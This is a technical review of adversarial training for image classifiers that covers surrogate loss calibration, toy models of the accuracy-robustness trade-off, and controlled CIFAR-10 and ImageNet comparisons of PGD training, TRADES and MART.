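Bringing a common loss, such as the logistic loss, close to its minimum under attack does not guarantee that the robust error is close to its minimum. Suppose all the data lie in a region so small that the attacker can move any input to any other, and the two labels are equally likely at every point. A network that gives the same answer everywhere has a robust error of 50%, the best possible, while one whose answer changes anywhere in the region has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always reach the wrong answer. Now suppose a network's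 scores are +0.01 in one half of the region and −0.01 in the other. Its robust error is 100%, but its worst-case logistic loss is 1.007 bits, close to the minimum of 1 bit for any network. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the robust error stays at 100%.

The same thing happens with every convex loss that falls as the score rises. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in 2020 that no convex surrogate is calibrated for the robust error of linear models, and identified non-convex losses as an alternative. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) corrected part of that analysis and extended it to non-linear models. They also proved that a calibrated loss can still be inconsistent unless the data meet further conditions. Meunier and colleagues (2022) also ruled out convex losses. According to Robey and colleagues, the theory does not yet cover BETA.

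Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) found the exact condition for two classes when the classifier can be any function. A continuous loss that decreases towards zero is consistent for every data distribution if and only if

$$\inf_s\ \tfrac12\big[\varphi(s)+\varphi(-s)\big]\ <\ \varphi(0)$$

The condition means that when both labels are equally likely, committing to an answer must give a lower expected loss than a score of zero. For a convex loss, the two expected losses are equal. They are also equal for the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(s), so all four example losses that Zhang and colleagues list (hinge, sigmoid, exponential and logistic) fail the condition. The ramp loss is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at a score of 1, and stays at 0 for higher scores. It meets the condition because committing to an answer gives an expected loss of ½, while a score of zero gives 1.

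The two versions of TRADES also behave differently on the coin-toss example. With the KL penalty, the network with scores of ±0.01 has a total loss barely above the minimum of 1 bit, despite its robust error of 100%. With the cross-entropy penalty at β = 6, its total loss is about 7 bits, while a constant score of 3 gives 3.9. Minimising the cross-entropy version therefore leads away from the fragile network here, because the entropy term is smaller for confident predictions. The example shows that the KL version is not consistent, but it doesn't prove that the cross-entropy version is.

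It is less clear how much this matters for photographs, because the example needs purely random labels and most images have an obvious label. If a network can drive the worst-case loss to zero, its robust error also goes to zero, even if the loss is not consistent in general. In 2024, Frank showed that under reasonable assumptions about the data, convex losses are consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is unique in a certain sense. The coin-toss example fails this condition because always answering +1 and always answering −1 are equally good. In 2025, she added bounds on how quickly the robust error approaches its minimum as the surrogate loss approaches its own.

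Losses that pass the test are harder to train with. The ramp loss is flat for every negative score, so an image that the network misclassifies under attack contributes no gradient, even though learning from those images matters most in adversarial training.

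## Model problems in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Even a training run that minimised the exact robust error could lose clean accuracy. Problems small enough to solve by hand show several causes of this loss, and each cause has a different remedy:

| Cause of the conflict | Remains with unlimited data? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution: no classifier is both accurate and robust | Yes | A smaller perturbation limit or a different task |
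| Model class: such a classifier exists, but not among the models considered | Yes | A richer model |
| Sample size: the model class contains it, but the data don't single it out | No | More data, or a better way of choosing among models that fit |
| Objective: the training loss is lowest at some other classifier | Yes | A different loss |

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, sort explanations of the tradeoff by distribution, model class and sample size. The training objective needs a separate category because the loss that training minimizes differs from the classification error used to evaluate the model.

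### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, define a problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by twice its mean, which moves the mean of the average to −0.03y and cuts accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because flipping the sign of x₁ requires a change of more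 than 1.

No classifier can get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 95%, which the classifier based on x₁ reaches.

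The proof considers an input with label +1 and x₁ = +1. The attack gives its weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so the result looks like a clean input with label −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. A classifier has to answer −1 to be accurate on the clean input and +1 to be robust to the attack. Clean inputs with a wrong reliable feature make up 5% of the data, and the attacker can disguise the other 95% as such inputs. Giving up one percentage point of clean accuracy can therefore raise robust accuracy by as much as 19 points.

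The theorem holds for every classifier and any amount of data, so the conflict comes from the distribution. The training loss still determines whether a classifier favors clean accuracy or robustness. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.04 here), Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on the ordinary hinge loss has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Training on the worst-case loss instead makes clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

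An idealised version of TRADES, which minimises the clean error plus β times the boundary error, would choose between the same two solutions. Averaging the weak features costs about 0.001 + 0.997β and relying on x₁ costs 0.05, so the better choice switches at a β of about 0.05. (This β multiplies counts of errors, so one can't compare it with β = 6 on a KL divergence.)

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label. Training on only the well-correlated pixels, without adversarial examples, produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

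### Labels that alternate on short intervals

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. The input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive on successive intervals of width ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative and those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive. The Bayes classifier, which gives the most likely label at every input, makes no errors on clean inputs. But every input is within ε of a point where the label changes, so an attacker can always change its answer.

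| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | ½ | 0 | ½ |

No classifier has a robust error below ½. The proof pairs each input in a negative interval with the positive input exactly ε to its right. If the classifier gets both right, the attacker can turn either into the other, so both count as boundary errors. Otherwise, it gets at least one of them wrong on clean data. If boundary errors have weight β, each pair therefore adds at least 2β or 1, whichever is smaller, to the weighted error count. The Bayes classifier is best when β is below ½, and a constant classifier is best above that.

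TRADES has the same extremes. As β goes to zero, only the clean loss remains and training selects the Bayes classifier. As β goes to infinity, Zhang and colleagues find that the solution approaches the classifier that always answers "positive", although always answering "negative" would do equally well. The prediction becomes constant because overlapping neighbourhoods link the whole interval, so a prediction that never changes within distance ε is the same everywhere. With the KL penalty, this constant is a probability of ½ for each class, while the entropy term in the cross-entropy version again favours a confident answer.

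### When the perturbation changes the correct answer

One objection to these examples is that the attacker changes the correct label. In the interval problem, x = 0.13 is positive, and the attacker can move it to 0.09. The Bayes classifier then outputs "negative", which is the true label at 0.09. The robust error still counts this as a mistake because it compares the output with the label of the original input.

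The objection applies to the first example too. After the attack, a typical input with x₁ = +1 has weak features that average −0.03. By Bayes' rule, the reliable feature adds ln 19, or about 2.9, to the log-odds of +1, and the weak features together add 2 × 0.03 × (−300) = −18. Among clean inputs with these values, the label −1 is about 3.5 million times as likely as +1, so the "fooled" classifier is giving the best available answer for that input.

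*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes between predicting correctly at every point in a neighbourhood and giving every point the same prediction as a correctly classified centre. The Bayes classifier for the intervals always meets the first condition, since it predicts the label at each perturbed point, but it never meets the second because its prediction changes within every neighbourhood. The paper also notes that agreement with the centre is worth little on its own, since a classifier that always predicts one class achieves it everywhere.

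Raghunathan and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only consistent perturbations, which leave the label probabilities unchanged. They also cite Min and colleagues (2020), who call an attacker "strong" if the perturbations can change the true target and prove that a conflict then persists even with unlimited data. Whether the toy examples apply to photographs depends on whether an attacker limited to ε = 8/255 is strong in this sense.

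### Distances between classes in real datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. If two classes are more than 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each image by at most ε can't make images from the two classes identical.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Twice the usual ε |
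|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of its classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

The distances exceed 2ε in every case, excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. For MNIST, this would hold even at the more common limit of ε = 0.3.

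They then prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An image of a cat starts at distance 0 from the cat class. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attack of size 0.031 leaves it at most 0.031 from that class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the prediction stays the same. The Gaussian features of Tsipras and colleagues have no such gap, because they can take any value in either class and the two classes therefore overlap.

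Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. They attribute the conflict to current training methods, mainly because these generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap. It raised the robust accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 from 48.6% to 52.3% with almost no change in clean accuracy. With PGD training, it raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Ordinary training reached 93.8% on clean images, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained even with dropout.

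The distance measurements are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite samples, while the theorem covers every image the distribution can produce. Images that lie between classes may exist but be rare, particularly in curated benchmarks. The test also doesn't measure whether the labels follow a learnable pattern. Randomly assigned labels would pass it too, apart from near-duplicates, since distinct images are always some distance apart. Constructing the classifier in the proof also requires knowing every possible image of each class. Tsipras and colleagues had already made the related point that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, a standard network may get its accuracy from fragile features that robust training would take away.

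### A robust classifier can exist and still be out of reach

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove a theorem about this gap between existence and learning. Each input in their problem has d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1 at random. An unknown rule φ assigns a label to every combination of these features. One further feature equals the label times a tiny number δ.

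The sign of the tiny feature always gives the right answer, so learning an accurate classifier is trivial. An attacker can set that feature to zero with a change of size δ, and the classifier must then rely on the large features. The rule φ would classify perfectly from these, but a learner must see nearly every combination to learn it. For 50,000 training examples, the theorem uses 23 dimensions, so the 22 large features have 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Any learner can only guess on the rest, so its average robust error is at least 49.4%.

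The classes here are well separated, because two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one large feature. They therefore meet the condition in the theorem of Yang and colleagues. However, no training method can find the robust classifier from a realistic amount of data, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

Prach and Lampert find a milder version of this in images. More training data reliably increased robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Like the tiny feature, some directions in the CIFAR-10 images allow high clean accuracy but carry too small a share of the variance for a robust classifier to use. However, most of their robust networks were designed to limit how fast the output can change, and they used a small ℓ2 perturbation limit of 36/255. The results are therefore more relevant to robust learning in general than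 to PGD training or TRADES.

The model class can also cause a conflict, as an example with three features shows. Let x₁ and x₂ be ±1 at random, let the label be their product, and let x₃ be δ times the label. A linear classifier that uses only x₃ is perfect on clean data and always wrong under an attack slightly larger than δ. Without x₃, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its robust accuracy is at most 75%. A classifier that multiplies the signs of x₁ and x₂ is both accurate and robust, but no linear model can compute this product. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran studied problems of this type, where simple classifiers are accurate but only complex ones are robust.

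Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the behaviour of deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Prach and Lampert add that their robust architectures can fit the training data robustly and fail only to generalise. Capacity could still matter, since fitting the training set doesn't show that a network can represent a rule that works on new images.

### Correct extra data can make a model worse

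Raghunathan and colleagues show that the correctly labelled perturbed images used in adversarial training can raise the clean error, even when the labels contain no noise and the model class contains a perfectly accurate and robust predictor. This is surprising because one would expect correctly labelled images to help, or at least not to hurt.

Their example is linear regression with three features and more weights than data points. The true weights are θ* = (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many weight vectors fit this point, and the method picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, (0, 0, 1). If the input (1, 1, 0) is added, also with target 1, the smallest-norm weights that fit both points are (½, ½, 1).

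The new weights are closer to θ* overall, with the squared distance falling from 1 to 0.5. But they add an error in the second feature's weight, which was correct before. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the clean error rises from 1 to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. If both variances were 1, it would fall to 0.5.

In general, let Σ be the covariance of the inputs. Let v be the part of the true weights that the extra data reveals and w the part that is still unknown. Their theorem states that the extra data lowers the clean error by

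$$v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

The first term is never negative and measures the benefit of learning v. The second can be negative, because the smallest-norm solution that fits v can introduce errors along directions the data do not constrain. In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0), which gives 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The harm disappears if Σ is the identity or if the data determine every weight, which makes w zero.

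This conflict is due to sample size, together with a preference for small weights that doesn't match the data. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore add more data through robust self-training. A standard model labels a large set of unlabelled images, and robust training then uses these images and the original data. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the resulting model's clean error never exceeds the standard model's and that its robust error equals its clean error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier workshop-length paper on a related curve-fitting problem, explains that the extra images need no human labels because a standard model already predicts them well from a few labelled examples.

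On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step attack at ε = 8/255, the method improved both accuracies:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD training with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images alone don't explain the gain in clean accuracy. A method that used the same images but enforced only consistent predictions on them reached 83.2% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy. Even with self-training, PGD training was 3.4 points less accurate than the standard network on clean images, so the practical result falls short of the theorem.

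The conflict also depends on the threat model. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

### The exact trade-off in linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study a case in which a conflict remains however much data there is. The inputs have p independent standard Gaussian features, the target is a linear function of them with weights θ₀ plus noise, and the attacker can add any change of ℓ2 length ε. The worst change for weights θ increases the size of the prediction error r by ε‖θ‖, so the loss becomes (|r| + ε‖θ‖)². Because r is Gaussian, its average size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Writing S for the clean risk per feature and N for ‖θ‖/√p,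 the adversarial risk is

$$A = S + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon N\sqrt{S}+\varepsilon^2N^2$$

Making the weights smaller reduces N but increases S. The best compromises are always the true weights multiplied by some number c between 0 and 1. If the noise and the true weights both have size 1 per feature and ε = 0.5, then:

| c | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true weights) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
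| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 (ignores the input) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true weights do worse under attack than a predictor that ignores its input. But the earlier objection applies here too, because the adversarial risk holds the target fixed even though the attack can shift the true linear function by half its typical size. If the target moved with the input, the true weights would minimize both risks.

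Javanmard and colleagues prove that adversarial training reaches this optimal curve as the number of examples per feature, n/p, grows. With fewer examples than features, moderate adversarial training also lowers the clean risk. With ten examples per feature, the clean risk starts to rise at quite small ε. Shrinkage explains both effects, since smaller weights reduce overfitting to noise when data are scarce but bias the estimate when data are plentiful. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) also connects adversarial training to methods that shrink parameters.

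The two regression analyses therefore reach different conclusions about the effect of more data. In the setting Raghunathan and colleagues study, more data eliminates the accuracy loss from robust training, because some predictor has zero standard error and zero robust error. Javanmard and colleagues study a setting with no such predictor, where more data makes the loss apparent.

In image experiments, more training data has both widened and narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit improved clean accuracy on small training sets, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it on large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit, that the gap in clean error shrank as the training set grew. A model by Min and colleagues may reconcile these results, because with a weak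 attacker its gap first widens with more data and later closes. The CIFAR-10 experiments used at most 50,000 training images, so they don't show whether the gap would close completely with more.

### Which label a perturbed input should have

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, locate part of the conflict in the training objective. Let p_d(x) be the true label probabilities at x and p(x) the network's. The usual robust error compares the network's prediction at every nearby x′ with the true probabilities at the original x. Their alternative, SCORE, compares it with the true probabilities at x′ itself:

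$$\text{usual: }\ \max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\qquad \text{SCORE: }\ \max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.7, and a nearby, clearer image is a cat with probability 0.9. If a network gives these probabilities, its robust error at the first image is at least 0.154 by the usual definition, but its SCORE is zero. The usual definition therefore favors predictions that are too flat. In the interval problem, the Bayes classifier would have the worst possible robust error and a SCORE of zero.

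No one can compute SCORE on real images, because it requires knowing how the true probabilities change from pixel to pixel. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL divergence with a true distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. If R is the usual robust error measured with that distance, and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the allowed set, then

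$$|R-C|\ \le\ \text{SCORE}\ \le\ R+C$$

Lowering R at first lowers the upper limit on SCORE, but once R falls below C, the lower limit begins to rise. With C = 0.12, for example, reducing R to 0.05 means SCORE is at least 0.07. In a one-dimensional test with this value of C, SCORE began to rise when R reached about 0.12. Pang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for robust overfitting.

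With a true distance, PGD training and TRADES are also more closely tied than with KL divergence. For β of at least 1, they prove that

$$R_{\text{PGD}}\ \le\ R_{\text{TRADES}}\ \le\ (1+2\beta)\,R_{\text{PGD}}$$

Both inequalities follow from the triangle inequality. The distance from the label to the perturbed prediction is at most the distance from the label to the clean prediction plus the distance from the clean prediction to the perturbed one, and these are the two parts of TRADES. Pang and colleagues call the objectives equivalent on this basis. The bounds mean that if one objective approaches zero, so does the other, but at β = 6 the objectives can differ by a factor of 13 and have quite different minima.

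Plain distances trained poorly, so in practice Pang and colleagues use squared error. For PGD training this means minimising ‖y − p(x′)‖², and for TRADES the squared error replaces KL divergence in the same way. They compared the losses using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and averaged five runs:

| Training | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
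| PGD training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

The gains are real but small, and they are poor evidence for the redefinition. The loss in these experiments still compares the perturbed prediction with the clean image's label or prediction, as in ordinary PGD training and TRADES. The shape of the penalty changed, since squared error can't exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit on badly misclassified images. The learning rate also differed between the two losses.

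Pang and colleagues also accept that an allowed change to an input normally doesn't change its most likely label. Robust accuracy is then the same under both definitions, and a model that outputs the true probabilities maximizes it. Their argument therefore explains how a training loss could lead a network away from an accurate and robust solution, but not why measured accuracy and robustness should conflict.

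Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Robust Alignment* that the objective matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and picked out the images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbations on these fragile images had almost no effect on the network's robustness, but it changed the clean accuracy, which improved at a suitable perturbation size. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

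Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between distances in the input and distances in the network's internal features. A simpler explanation would be that the network can't classify these images correctly under every perturbation up to ε, so training it to do so lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness. In either case, requiring robustness at the same ε for every image causes part of the loss in clean accuracy, and changing the objective can recover that part without more data or a larger network.

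## Controlled comparisons on image benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES beat PGD training by almost ten percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When other researchers trained models with both methods under the same conditions and tested them with AutoAttack, the lead was usually about one point. Changing the stopping point, weight decay, weight averaging or training data can each shift robust accuracy by more than one point.

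### The original comparison

Zhang and colleagues used a WRN-34-10, a perturbation limit of 0.031 and a PGD-20 test:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31% |

At β = 1, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD training. Raising β to 6 increased robust accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. TRADES then led PGD training by 9.6 points in robust accuracy, but part of that gap comes from the choice of β, since the two networks also differ in clean accuracy. Linear interpolation between the two TRADES results gives a robust accuracy of about 51.8% at PGD training's clean accuracy of 87.30%, which is 4.8 points above the robust accuracy of PGD training.

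The PGD figures are for the network that Mądry and colleagues had published. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own PGD network, which had a clean accuracy of 85.49%, and used it for transfer attacks, which compute perturbations on one network and apply them to another. With perturbations from an ordinarily trained network, accuracy was 87.60% for TRADES (β = 1) and 84.39% for PGD training. This 3.2-point gap nearly equals the difference in clean accuracy, because the attack lowered each network's accuracy by only about one point. Perturbations computed on one robust network and applied to the other were stronger, and lowered accuracy by 18.5 points for TRADES and 19.5 for PGD training.

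The same experiments included three older methods that add a penalty to the clean loss. Stability training, which uses random Gaussian noise as the perturbation, had 0.15% accuracy under attack, and the input-gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez had 0%. A method by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, which uses the label loss on adversarial examples as the penalty, reached 85.25% accuracy on clean images and 45.89% under attack. Stability training resembles TRADES without the search for a damaging perturbation, so its low accuracy under attack suggests that most of TRADES's robustness comes from that search.

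TRADES also won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions and used small ImageNet pictures. The organisers scored each network by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it, and the TRADES entry scored 11.41% higher than the runner-up. This is weak evidence about the objective because contest entries differ in far more than their loss.

### Reading the β sweep as a curve

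Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested each network with PGD-20. The last two columns of this selection follow from their figures:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost since the row above | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | | 58.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 | 63.6% |
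| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 | 64.7% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 | 65.8% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 | 66.2% |

Changing β moves TRADES along a curve of the clean and robust accuracies it can reach with this network and training recipe. A better method would give more robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, all along the curve. Comparing one network from each of two methods can't show whether one method is better or the two are at different points on the same curve, unless one network is at least as good on both measures.

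When β is small, each point of clean accuracy lost comes with a gain of several points in robust accuracy, but by β = 5 the gain is only a third of a point. The last increase in β adds 0.39 points of robust accuracy, about the same as the reported spread of 0.33. Across the whole table, clean error rises from 8.7% to 18.3% while boundary error falls from 64.8% to 31.1%, so robust error falls by 24 points.

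The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy is much smaller on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving with more training, so researchers train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this practice harms adversarial training, an effect they called robust overfitting. They repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and measured test accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

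It appeared on all four datasets and with both norms. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the highest robust accuracy at any point, and the second is the average over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0%, then 54.4% | 74.8%, then 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8%, then 48.6% | 71.6%, then 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 28.1%, then 21.4% | 43.2%, then 37.5% |
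| ImageNet | 37.3%, then 14.5% | 37.0%, then 5.2% |

TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues retrained it on a wide ResNet, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. PGD training was 0.9 points ahead at the peak, but TRADES was 0.8 points ahead at the end. In the original comparison, Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate for TRADES at epoch 75 and kept the network from epoch 76, near its peak. They compared it with a published PGD network whose robust accuracy was 47.04%. That is close to the 48.6% at which the PGD run of Rice and colleagues ended, which suggests that the published network had trained well past its peak.

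Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the test images rather than separate validation images, which inflates the peak figures for both methods. The inflation matters little for the comparison between the objectives, but it does affect the claim that early stopping alone matches the best methods.

They also tested remedies other than early stopping. Gentler learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and reached lower peak performance. Weight penalties, cutout (which blanks out part of each image) and mixup (which trains on blends of two images) did not improve on early stopping. Changing the network's size did not eliminate overfitting. Only semi-supervised training, which uses extra unlabelled images, improved on early stopping, but its test accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next.

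### Weight decay and other settings

The comparison by Rice and colleagues was also unbalanced. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that basic training settings were highly inconsistent across published work. On CIFAR-10, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, enough to outweigh the improvement from a new method. They also examined batch size, optimiser, activation function, label smoothing and the handling of batch normalisation during the attack.

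In slides for the same paper, Pang and colleagues use weight decay to explain why three studies ranked the two objectives differently. The higher value in this table is two and a half times the lower one:

| Study | Weight decay in PGD training | Weight decay in TRADES | More robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Lower | Lower | TRADES |
| Rice and colleagues | Higher | Lower | PGD training |
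| Sven Gowal and colleagues (2020) | Higher | Higher | TRADES |

TRADES outperformed PGD training in both studies that gave the two methods equal weight decay. The first study compared networks at different stages of training, so the second, by Gowal and colleagues, is better evidence. PGD training had a small lead in the runs by Rice and colleagues, but its higher weight decay may explain that lead.

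### PGD training, TRADES and MART under AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues, in *Robust Alignment*, retrained three of the objectives from a common codebase. They averaged three runs and chose each run's checkpoint by its accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, so AutoAttack played no part in the choice. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
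|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 77.93 / 46.70 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 82.78 / 50.89 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 49.83 / 25.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 56.84 / 27.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 39.70 / 17.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 45.57 / 21.07 |

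On CIFAR-10, TRADES has 0.9 points higher robust accuracy than PGD training with either network, but 2.1 to 3.3 points lower clean accuracy. The researchers who proposed SCORE and Bui and colleagues also found TRADES more robust, by 0.75 and 1.7 points. The published networks that Croce and Hein tested differed by nine points in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so most of that difference probably came from something other than the loss.

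On the harder datasets neither objective is consistently more robust. The clearest difference is on Tiny-ImageNet with the larger network, where TRADES is 3.4 points more accurate on clean images and equally robust. The table has only one TRADES result per row, so it doesn't show whether TRADES with a smaller β would match the clean accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 and still be more robust.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MART outperformed PGD training under a weak attack, 10-step PGD, with 53.61% accuracy compared with 51.81%. Its lead shrank to 0.15 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack and disappeared under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the larger MART network led by 0.7 and 1.1 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 3.1 and 2.2 points lower.

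In 2022, Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli took the opposite approach and tried to recover clean accuracy with helper-based adversarial training (HAT). HAT pushes a further copy of each image beyond the adversarial one and trains the network to give this helper the label that an ordinary network predicts. This is meant to keep the margin around an image from growing wider than necessary. *Robust Alignment* lists HAT at 59.19% clean and 23.75% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, which is 3.8 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.8 points lower in robust accuracy than the retrained TRADES network. The HAT figures come from earlier publications, so the training settings may differ, but HAT seems to improve clean accuracy without improving accuracy under AutoAttack.

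Comparing PGD training with Goodfellow's half-and-half loss provides a more direct test of the weight on the adversarial term. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained both on CIFAR-10, along with TRADES at β = 1:

| Training | ResNet-18, clean / AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.32% / 44.37% | 87.32% / 46.11% |
| Half clean, half PGD loss | 87.34% / 40.06% | 89.27% / 44.81% |
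| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88% / 40.32% | 87.20% / 49.81% |

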